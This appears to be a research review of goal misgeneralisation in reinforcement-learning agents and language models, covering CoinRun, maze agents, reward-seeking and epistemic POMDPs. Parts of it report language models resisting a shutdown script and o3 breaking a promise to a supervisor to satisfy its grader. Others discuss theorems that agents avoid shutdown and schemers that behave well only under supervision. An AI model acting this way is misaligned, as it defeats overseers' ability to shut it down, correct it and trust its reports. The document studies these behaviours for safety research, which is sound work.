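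### Why the reward could not settle the matter

On every training level, an agent that went to the coin and an agent that went to the right-hand end would have earned the same score. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin, but it could not determine which of the two policies the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when the network can learn it from simpler features, or when it gives more frequent feedback than the real goal.

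Their game of keys and chests illustrates the second possibility. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys, and uses each key to open one chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

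Here, collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly, because the agent had to open chests to earn anything. But it collected keys more often than it opened chests, and collecting them usually led to reward. The agent appears to have learned to pursue keys as a goal, though they were only a means to the reward.

### How much variety in training is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels made agents go for it far more often at test. Randomising it in more levels helped further. In *coinrun videos*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level also learned to collect it wherever it was.

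Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to change what the agents learned, which is striking because ignoring the coin would have lost them so little reward. An agent that runs right often bumps into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report a later experiment in which the same kind of agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels with random placement. At that rate, a perfect coin-seeker would collect the coin in at most an extra 0.8 per cent of training levels (0.02 × 0.41).

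Including a few levels where the intended goal and the substitute call for different behaviour isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of such levels in three grid games. When the substitute was "go to the corner" or "collect keys", ordinary training produced agents that pursued it until the share reached about 10 per cent. When the substitute was "go to the dish", 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

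They also proved that rare exceptions in training can fail to help. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average. If only 1 per cent of levels are informative, a policy that earns nothing on them but does as well as possible on the rest loses at most 0.01, so training can stop there. If nearly every level after training is informative, the same policy can lose almost all the reward. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy.

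One remedy is to change what training optimises. The regret of a policy on a level is the best achievable score minus the policy's score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret and train the agent on those. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks more of those levels. In theory, this guarantees low regret on the levels the adversary can choose. Some policy has no regret on any of them, so a policy within 0.01 of the optimum has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of them.

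Practical versions usually beat ordinary training, and the best one generalised correctly at every non-zero share of informative levels tested. But that version calculated the best achievable score exactly. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce the awkward cases and a reward function that scores them correctly. For situations that designers can't produce before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert.

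### Keeping two reward functions in mind

Armstrong and colleagues tried to deal with the ambiguity after training instead of preventing it. Their agent, ACE, first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving reward information. An algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for reaching the coin.

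ACE could use the candidate rewards in two ways. A "prudent" version maximised their average. In training, the agent receives both rewards together, but when the coin is not at the right-hand end, reaching that end alone gives only half of the available reward, so the agent has a reason to collect the coin as well. The other version showed a person one image typical of each candidate and asked which was right. With that one answer, the agent could train further using only its own estimate of the coin reward.

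| Agent | Share of 50,000 test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat random rightward movement. Armstrong and colleagues describe one level where it kept jumping against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it, while ACE went back for the coin. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, although their paper presents the result as solving the CoinRun problem. ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and it had seen example images of the new kind of level before its test. An agent that first encounters a moved coin in deployment has no such images to compare.

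Still, the experiment separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the agent's uncertainty about it. ACE's training rewards were as ambiguous as the standard agent's, but ACE behaved differently because it kept both interpretations of them, which gave it something to query.

### An argument from compatible rewards to avoiding shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use CoinRun as the opening example of a more general argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one member of the set, with every member equally likely, and ask how the agent would respond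 to an opportunity to shut down in a state it never visited in training.

The argument goes as follows:

1. From the new state, the agent can shut down or move on to other states, none of which occurred in training.
2. Training puts no limits on the rewards of these states, so rearranging those rewards always produces another compatible function.
3. Take a compatible function that makes shutting down the best choice. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to.
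4. The agent can collect the larger reward only once by shutting down, but again and again from the other state. If it gives enough weight to the future, it now avoids shutdown.
5. With *n* such states there are *n* different swaps. Each function that favours shutdown is therefore matched by at least *n* that don't, and the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay forever in one of three rooms, and each step's reward counts for 75 per cent as much as the previous step's. A room's total value is then 4 times its reward. If shutdown has a reward of 1 and each room 0.2, shutting down is better, by 1 to 0.8. If shutdown swaps rewards with any one room, that room is worth 4 and shutdown only 0.2, so staying on is better in three of the four arrangements. If each step's reward instead counts for 90 per cent as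 much as the previous step's, a room is worth 10 times its reward, and staying on is better even in the original arrangement, by 2 to 1.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that theorems like theirs also rely on a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of separate rewards over time.

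Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but rejects the assumption that all compatible reward functions are equally likely. He asks the reader to imagine finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. Under that assumption, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each extra option. But people who have learned not to steal can apply what they learned to an albino snake. Thorstad argues that current AI systems likewise learn features such as "theft" and "snake" and apply them to new cases. A system with experience of shutdown requests might therefore recognise a new one and comply.

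CoinRun gives Thorstad some support, but also a reason for caution. If every unvisited state had an arbitrary reward, the agent should have headed somewhere arbitrary when the coin was moved. Instead it went right, and Langosco and colleagues saw this behaviour across several random seeds, so training clearly constrained what it did in new states. But the agent carried over the wrong feature, going right rather than towards the coin. Rejecting the equal probabilities removes the reason to expect *n*/(*n* + 1), but leaves open which feature a system will carry into a new situation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that question.

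Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted most, answering later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions account for much of the resistance. A general preference for staying on should not have been so sensitive to wording, although Grok 4's 72 per cent is hard to explain by wording alone.

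### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Krakovna and Kramar built on a theorem that Alexander Turner had proved with Prasad Tadepalli. Turner, however, argued in 2022 that reward is not the "optimization target" of agents trained with reinforcement learning. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and people wrongly assume that an agent trained by reward will pursue reward.

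The update rule of a typical policy-gradient algorithm, the type Turner had in mind, shows what he means:

change in weights = step size × (reward obtained − reward expected) × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward is a multiplier in a calculation during training, and in CoinRun it does not appear in the image the network receives. When a run to the right ends at the coin, the update strengthens whatever was steering the agent at the time, such as a tendency to go right when the way is clear. The update can't strengthen thoughts about reward, because the agent had none. Turner gives the example of a cleaning robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, its training has given it habits of tidying and no obvious reason to seize the button.

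Critics disagree about how far this extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply to Turner from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another reply is that training selects for reward-seeking. A system that understands its situation well will earn at least as much reward by choosing the action it expects to be rewarded as by trying to do the task, and more whenever the scoring is flawed, so updates over a long training run should favour the first habit. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that varied training might help reward-seeking in particular, because a habit that works in every environment gets strengthened in all of them.

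Turner answers that training that selects for getting reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that seek reward. The CoinRun result supports this for a small network with no concept of reward. Language models are different because they have read about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has since accepted that training could strengthen their thoughts about them.

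The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. A model that tries to score well with its grader, the program that scores its answers, behaves just like one that tries to help its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They taught a second copy the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should put finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does.

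They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish a coding task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
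|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. During the run, the model also became more sensitive to the grader on matters of pure coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. The rise in sensitivity to the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the others. In some transcripts, the model described the conflict, predicted that the grader would run unit tests, and then broke its promise.

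This is strong evidence against a broad reading of Turner's claim, that trained systems don't act on beliefs about reward. It doesn't refute a narrower reading, that training doesn't by default produce models that choose reward over everything else or try to take control of the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their tests don't show a model doing either of the things Turner ruled out by default.

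The result also shows a limit of the remedy that worked in CoinRun. Moving the coin in a few training levels lowers the score of an agent that just runs to the right, so training can correct it. A model that correctly works out what each grader wants also scores well in the new cases, so adding more of them produces no errors for training to correct.

### What to expect from a new input

These views lead to different predictions about how a system will respond to inputs that were not in its training. On Turner's account, the system will repeat the habits that went with whatever features the new input shares with rewarded situations. This fits the agent that ran through the wall and the one that went for keys it already had. The account also predicts that a system will keep responding to a familiar cue as before, even if everything that made the cue useful is gone.

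If a system seeks reward, what matters most to it about an unfamiliar input is any clue to how it will be scored. It might investigate an anomaly thoroughly if it expects marks for checking but ignore the same anomaly if it expects marks for finishing, so its response could reverse without any change in the task, as o3's did. When no grader seems to be present, Højmark and colleagues expect the system's behaviour to lose its connection to what the developers intended.

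Krakovna and Kramar's random draw predicts little about what the agent will do in any single new state, except that it will tend to avoid choices that end its opportunities. Thorstad would expect the agent to treat a new state much like the most relevant cases it has learned from, so that prediction depends on whether training included any relevant cases.

Researchers who think several motives could survive training disagree about what happens once supervision ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of system that fit training equally well: those that seek whatever gets their behaviour selected, "schemers" that want selection for the sake of some later goal, and "kludges", whose patchwork of other motives produces the right behaviour. In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the model's author expects that the first kind will,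 more likely than not, behave in deployment much as it did in training. Ngo and colleagues expect policies with misaligned long-range goals to behave well only while they predict penalties for doing otherwise, and to seek power more directly once they detect that training is over. Such a system would change its behaviour when it noticed that an input was unfamiliar, whereas the CoinRun agent failed because moving the coin did not change its behaviour.

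## Maze agents: how the order of training decides which new objects they pursue

Companies usually train a language model in several stages, each with its own data or reward, and what a system learns in one stage can affect what it learns in the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in agents simple enough that they could train hundreds of them. They trained each agent to fetch one object, then trained some of the agents to fetch another. Finally, they put every agent in mazes with two objects that it had never had to choose between.

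### The mazes and the test

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it, so an eleven-step route scores zero overall. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The agent receives an image of the whole maze and, like the CoinRun agent, has no memory of earlier frames.

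There are 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. Their main analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They later trained 190 more on schedules that included distractors, extra objects that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

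For the test, Brown and Young added green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Only 66 pairs consisted of two objects that had both served as goals. Even those pairs were unfamiliar to the 108 main agents, whose training mazes had never contained two objects at once.

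As in CoinRun, the training reward doesn't determine which new objects an agent will pursue. An agent trained to fetch a red cross gets the same reward whether it has learned to approach red things, crosses, or any object.

### Consistent choices

To test whether the agents chose consistently between objects they had never been trained to choose between, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. The difference between two scores predicts how often an agent will reach one object before the other, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The scores can work only if an agent's choices are consistent. For example, no set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose a red cross over a blue ring, a blue ring over a black plus, and a black plus over a red cross.

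Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.7 per cent of the time, excluding near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

A network could produce this kind of consistent ranking simply by steering towards whatever looks most like its old goal, because objects can be ranked by resemblance. The agents also left most objects alone. The average object scored below zero, the score for reaching nothing, although agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more of the new objects.

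### Which features count

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Among the agents with one stage of training, the preference for crosses was strongest and the preference for black was weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Researchers call a feature salient if a system easily learns to rely on it. The balance between shape and colour depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. If every reward function compatible with training were equally likely, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, each agent could still have a consistent ranking, but the rankings wouldn't show a pattern like this across agents.

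The pattern depends on the setting. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to their type of image-processing network, which earlier studies had found to favour shape over colour. But Langosco and colleagues, who also used an image-processing network, had found a preference for colour in a different maze. They trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents generally went for the gem.

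To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A computer image stores red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Those agents had probably learned to detect the yellow line through the green grid, so their apparent preference for shape was mostly a preference for the green component of yellow.

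Which grid an agent relied on was arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes, some agents developed different preferences despite being equally good at reaching objects. Of 512 agents, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable.

Brown and Young used one seed per agent. They argue that having many similar training schedules largely substitutes for repeating seeds. That seems reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but it gives weaker support for explanations of any single agent's behavior, including the ones below.

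### Early goals persist and block new ones

One agent learned first to fetch a blue diamond, then a red cross. After the second stage, it pursued crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, preference scores for features that appeared only in the first goal were much higher than in matched agents that had never trained on those features.

The second-stage reward neither reinforced these preferences nor penalized them. Without distractors, a maze with a red cross contains no diamonds, so an agent that would chase a diamond loses no reward.

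Another agent learned to fetch a red diamond and then a red cross. It ended up with a stronger preference for red and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. On average, when the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the new feature grew much less than it otherwise would have.

Psychologists call this effect blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Leon Kamin discovered it in rats. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue added alongside the first. The Rescorla-Wagner model explains this with two principles set out in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*: animals learn only from errors in predicting reward, and the predictions from all the cues present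 add up. If the first cue already predicts the whole reward, the animal makes no error from which to learn about the second.

Something similar seems to happen in the maze. An agent that already approaches red objects will reach many red crosses from the start of the second stage, so training has little to correct. When the goal changed, an agent's score usually dropped and then recovered quickly. On some schedules it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing one of the new goal's features.

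### Predicting an agent from its training history

Brown and Young turned this idea into a method for predicting an agent's choices from a list of its past goals. They call it latent policy gradients. "Latent" refers to a few hidden numbers that stand in for the agent's 4.8 million weights. The method works as follows:

1. Describe each object by its colour and its shape. With four colours and six shapes, there are ten features.
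2. Give each feature a value, calculated from the ten hidden numbers. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. Turn values into choices. The chance of reaching object *a* rather than object *b* or neither is *e*^*V*(*a*) / (*e*^*V*(*a*) + *e*^*V*(*b*) + 1), where *V* is an object's value.
4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing the hidden numbers in 100 small steps, each of which makes the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term rewards some randomness, so the goal's value levels off at a target instead of growing for ever.
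5. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from the numbers the first stage left behind.
6. Predict the agent's choice for every pair of test objects.

The same 57 constants apply to every agent. They include how strongly training affects each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Brown and Young set them by comparing the method's predictions with the choices of real agents.

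If training on one feature had no effect on the others, and each stage ran until the goal's value reached its target, the simulated training would reduce to one rule:

change in a feature's value = (target − object's current value) × (feature's strength / total strength of the object's features).

For example, suppose the target is 1.5, all values start at zero, and red, diamond and cross have strengths of 1, 1 and 2. Brown and Young's fitted target is close to this, at 1.43, and their fitted strengths of 4.5, 3.5 and 8.9 are in roughly the same proportions.

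Training on a red diamond closes a gap of 1.5 and splits it equally, so red and diamond each get 0.75. A red cross is therefore worth 0.75 at the start of the second stage. Red gets a third of the remaining 0.75, and cross gets two-thirds.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
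| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the third row, diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red gets stronger, and cross ends up with half the value it has after training on the red cross alone. Suppose the agent meets a blue diamond and a blue cross, and blue has a value of zero. If it trained on the red diamond first, the formula gives the diamond a 44 per cent chance and the cross 35 per cent. With the order reversed, the diamond has a 31 per cent chance and the cross 51 per cent.

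If the two goals had shared no feature, the order would not have mattered in this simplified version, because neither stage would have changed the starting value of the other stage's goal. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only between goals that shared a feature.

The full method also allows for resemblance between features. In the fitted constants, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, a shape no agent had trained on, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. This lets the method predict responses to new shapes, but only because Brown and Young had already seen how some agents responded to them, since it has no constant for a colour or shape outside its data.

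The rule also predicts that a third stage of training, on red crosses, would lower the value of both features. In the last row of the table, red and cross are each worth 1, so a red cross is worth 2, which is above the target. Rescorla found a similar effect in conditioning experiments, where two cues that had each been paired with a reward lost strength when the same reward followed both together. Brown and Young stopped at two stages, so they didn't test this prediction.

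### How accurate the predictions are

The table compares the method with simpler versions of itself. The middle columns show how often each version picked the object that an agent reached more often, excluding near-ties. The "relative choice" column excludes the share of episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The last column shows the error in the predicted probabilities (lower is better).

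| What the prediction uses | Correct, all outcomes | Correct, relative choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% | 0.151 |
| All goals, ignoring order | 87.1% | 78.6% | 0.153 |
| Last goal only | 77.3% | 71.7% | 0.204 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | – | – | 0.368 |

An agent's history clearly matters, because predictions based only on its last goal are much worse than predictions based on all its goals. But adding the order of the goals improves predictions very little. One reason is that half of the 96 two-stage agents had goals with no feature in common, so order should hardly matter for them. Brown and Young also suspect that their method doesn't yet fully capture order effects. Order helped more when they fitted the constants to one-stage agents alone and then predicted the two-stage agents, with an error of 0.185 when they included order and 0.202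 when they didn't.

Even scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices leave an error of 0.092, so the method could not have reached zero. More than half of its remaining shortfall comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. An agent may favour red crosses in particular, beyond favouring red objects and crosses in general. Brown and Young tried a version that allowed for such combinations, but its overall error was higher, at 0.161. They had removed the resemblances between features from that version to limit the number of constants.

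### From mazes to language models

The closest parallel in language models is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to assign ships to trading runs in an invented world. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. When later tasks made them choose between fairness and profit, models that had read the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and models that had read the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time. As in the maze, the later training was consistent with two motives, and the earlier training determined which one the models followed.

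This effect was easy to overturn. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the later examples (2 per cent) to favour the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent in the first group and profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent in the second. The altered charter models' output still mentioned and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questioning the models would not have revealed the change.

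In most of these experiments, the later stage trained the models to imitate example answers. In a test with a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent after imitation but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The maze agents learned by reinforcement in both stages, so the parallel with them is weakest when the language models are trained in the most similar way. Baines and colleagues also used one seed for most of their comparisons.

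In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that training on example answers quickly set the stances that models expressed on topics such as immigration. A later stage, which trained the models to favour some answers over others, rarely changed those stances much, because the favoured and rejected answers in the standard data took nearly the same positions. When the data contrasted the positions clearly, the later stage did change the models' stances. So an early preference may persist because later training doesn't favour an alternative, which would also explain why the maze agent kept chasing diamonds.

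In the maze, the first goal limited what the second could add, but in an experiment with language models, the more recent text had more influence on later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a small model on the same two batches of text in opposite orders, one about safety and one from the general web. All the copies then received the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by training to be more helpful. During that last stage, refusal rates fell by an average of 21 percentage points in models trained on the safety text last, and by 36 points in models trained on it first.

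Lu and colleagues also compared models trained only on safety text before fine-tuning with models trained only on web text. The two groups behaved almost identically after fine-tuning but diverged under the same further training. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of how three common training methods combine, gives one reason the order of stages can matter. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on situations that its own current behaviour produces, so earlier stages also change its training data.

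The finding most likely to apply beyond the maze is that the reward in the last stage of training may not be enough to predict what a system will do with something new. The rankings themselves, such as crosses over colours, come from one kind of network in one kind of maze. The method also depends on knowing in advance which features matter. The maze's designers chose its ten features, but nobody has a comparable list for the situations a language model encounters.

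The maze also limited how an agent could respond. Without memory, an agent could approach an unfamiliar object or leave it alone, but it couldn't try the object once and choose differently the next time.

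## Guessing games: why the best policy in training can be the wrong one at test time

To learn from a first try, the maze agents would have needed both a memory and training that rewarded using it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary training can fail to reward the use of memory even when the reward function is correct and the new situations come from the same source as the old ones.

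They give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map from its training zoos perfectly, so following the map earns the most reward in training. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps of new zoos, it will do better there by looking through the windows.

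### A game of guessing labels

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. In each episode, the agent gets one picture and guesses its label. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action, and then tested it on new pictures.

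The agent gave the same label to a picture at every step, so if its first guess was wrong, all the others were too. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake. The other tried labels from most to least probable, moving on after each mistake. All three performed equally well in training.

Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. In 40 per cent of such cases, an agent that keeps guessing "shirt" never succeeds. Elimination takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 guesses on average, of which 0.5 are wrong. The table compares several policies on this picture and on a training picture whose label the agent knows, again with three possible labels and a limit of 20 guesses.

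| Policy | Wrong guesses, training picture | Wrong guesses, new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the top guess | 0 | 8.0 |
| Guess at random every time | 2 | 2.0 |
| Top guess once, then guess at random | 0 | 1.2 |
| Eliminate wrong guesses | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that repeats the same guess does worse on a new picture than one that guesses at random. Rahme (2022) explains in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that this is because even random guessing eventually succeeds.

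### Why training does not teach elimination

Once the agent has learned the training labels, it never makes a second guess in training, so its reward doesn't depend on what it would do after a mistake. An agent with a memory could earn more while it still makes mistakes by ruling out labels it has already tried, but this advantage disappears as it learns the pictures. The DQN agent couldn't have learned to rule out labels, because it chose each guess from the picture alone.

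Training on more pictures reduces the damage but does not remove its cause. If the top guess is right 99 per cent of the time, repeating it loses an average of 0.2 points per picture under the 20-guess limit. Elimination loses an average of 0.01 points if the second guess is always right. Repetition still loses twenty times as many points, and the agent still gets no reward in training for switching.

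The difference also depends on the number of guesses. If only the first guess counted, always giving the most probable label would be the best policy both in training and at test time. Image classification usually works this way, with one answer per picture. Ghosh and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning therefore has a generalisation problem that ordinary classification doesn't.

### The epistemic POMDP

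In a Markov decision process, the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), some of that information is hidden. The guessing game is in effect a POMDP for an agent that has trained on a limited number of pictures. The picture determines the label, but the agent doesn't know the full rule that connects them, so the label of a new picture is hidden from it.

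Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP, which works as follows:

1. Start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible environment, and update it on the training data *D*.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment *M* from the updated probabilities and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Let the agent observe the current state, but not which environment was drawn.
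4. Give the agent the rewards that *M* specifies.

In the guessing game, each *M* is a complete rule for labelling pictures. The optimal policy π maximises

the sum over environments *M* of *P*(*M* | *D*) × *J*(π, *M*),

where *J*(π, *M*) is the expected total reward of π in *M*. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the training pictures alone. Both objectives use the same reward function, but they average over different sets of possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the prior is correct, the sum equals the expected reward at test. The policy that maximises it is therefore Bayes-optimal for the new situation. In general this policy needs a memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

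A policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of being in an environment where each press of a button earns 1 point, and a 1 per cent chance of being in one where each press loses 200 points. Always pressing is the best policy in 99 per cent of cases, but its average reward is −1.01 per step. Pressing at random half the time loses half as much on average.

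Another of their examples has two equally likely environments and two buttons. The first button earns 1 point in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and the second button does the reverse. Doing nothing earns 0. Each button averages −0.5 points, so an agent without memory should do nothing, even though an agent that knew its environment would always press a button. An agent with memory and at least two steps should press a button to find out which environment it is in, then press whichever button earns 1 point on every later step.

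### Randomness as a substitute for memory

An agent that can't remember its mistakes can still vary its guesses. If it chooses a label with probability π each time, it needs an average of 1/π guesses to reach that label. To minimise the expected number of guesses, it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of the probability it assigns to that label. In the example above, this means guessing "shirt" about 47 per cent of the time, "coat" 33 per cent and "dress" 19 per cent, which gives 1.68 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to its beliefs, at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, gives an average of 2 wrong guesses, the same as choosing all three labels equally often.

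Designers often add a reward for random behaviour in training, but Ghosh and colleagues show that randomness that ignores what the agent knows can fail badly. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. After a failure, the agent starts again. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first choice and keeps to it, which succeeds in half of all attempts. If the agent also turns away from its chosen side 10 per cent of the time at each of the other nine choices, it succeeds in only 19 per cent of attempts.

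Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested how randomness in choosing actions affects trained agents' scores on Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with computer-generated levels. Keshari's networks gave a probability to each action, and the agent could either choose actions at random with those probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one. On new levels of Miner, sampling scored 5.93 and always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, while a completely random agent scored 1.17. Both methods used the same weights, so neither the reward nor the training can explain the difference.

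One plausible reason is that an agent that always takes its most probable action keeps repeating moves that fail, although Keshari didn't isolate the cause. Randomness doesn't always help. In another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored 25.8, while random choice scored 22.9.

### LEEP: acting randomly where policies disagree

Calculating the true probabilities of all possible environments is impractical for games that an agent observes as images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP):

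1. Draw several overlapping sets of levels from the training levels, allowing repeats.
2. Train one policy on each set. Reward it for playing well, and penalise it for differing from the combined policy.
3. To form the combined policy, take the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose three members give "left" a probability of 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.1. The average would be 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. LEEP's rule gives each direction 0.5, because at least one member strongly favours each. If all four members favour left, so does the combined policy. LEEP therefore acts more randomly where its members disagree, and their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

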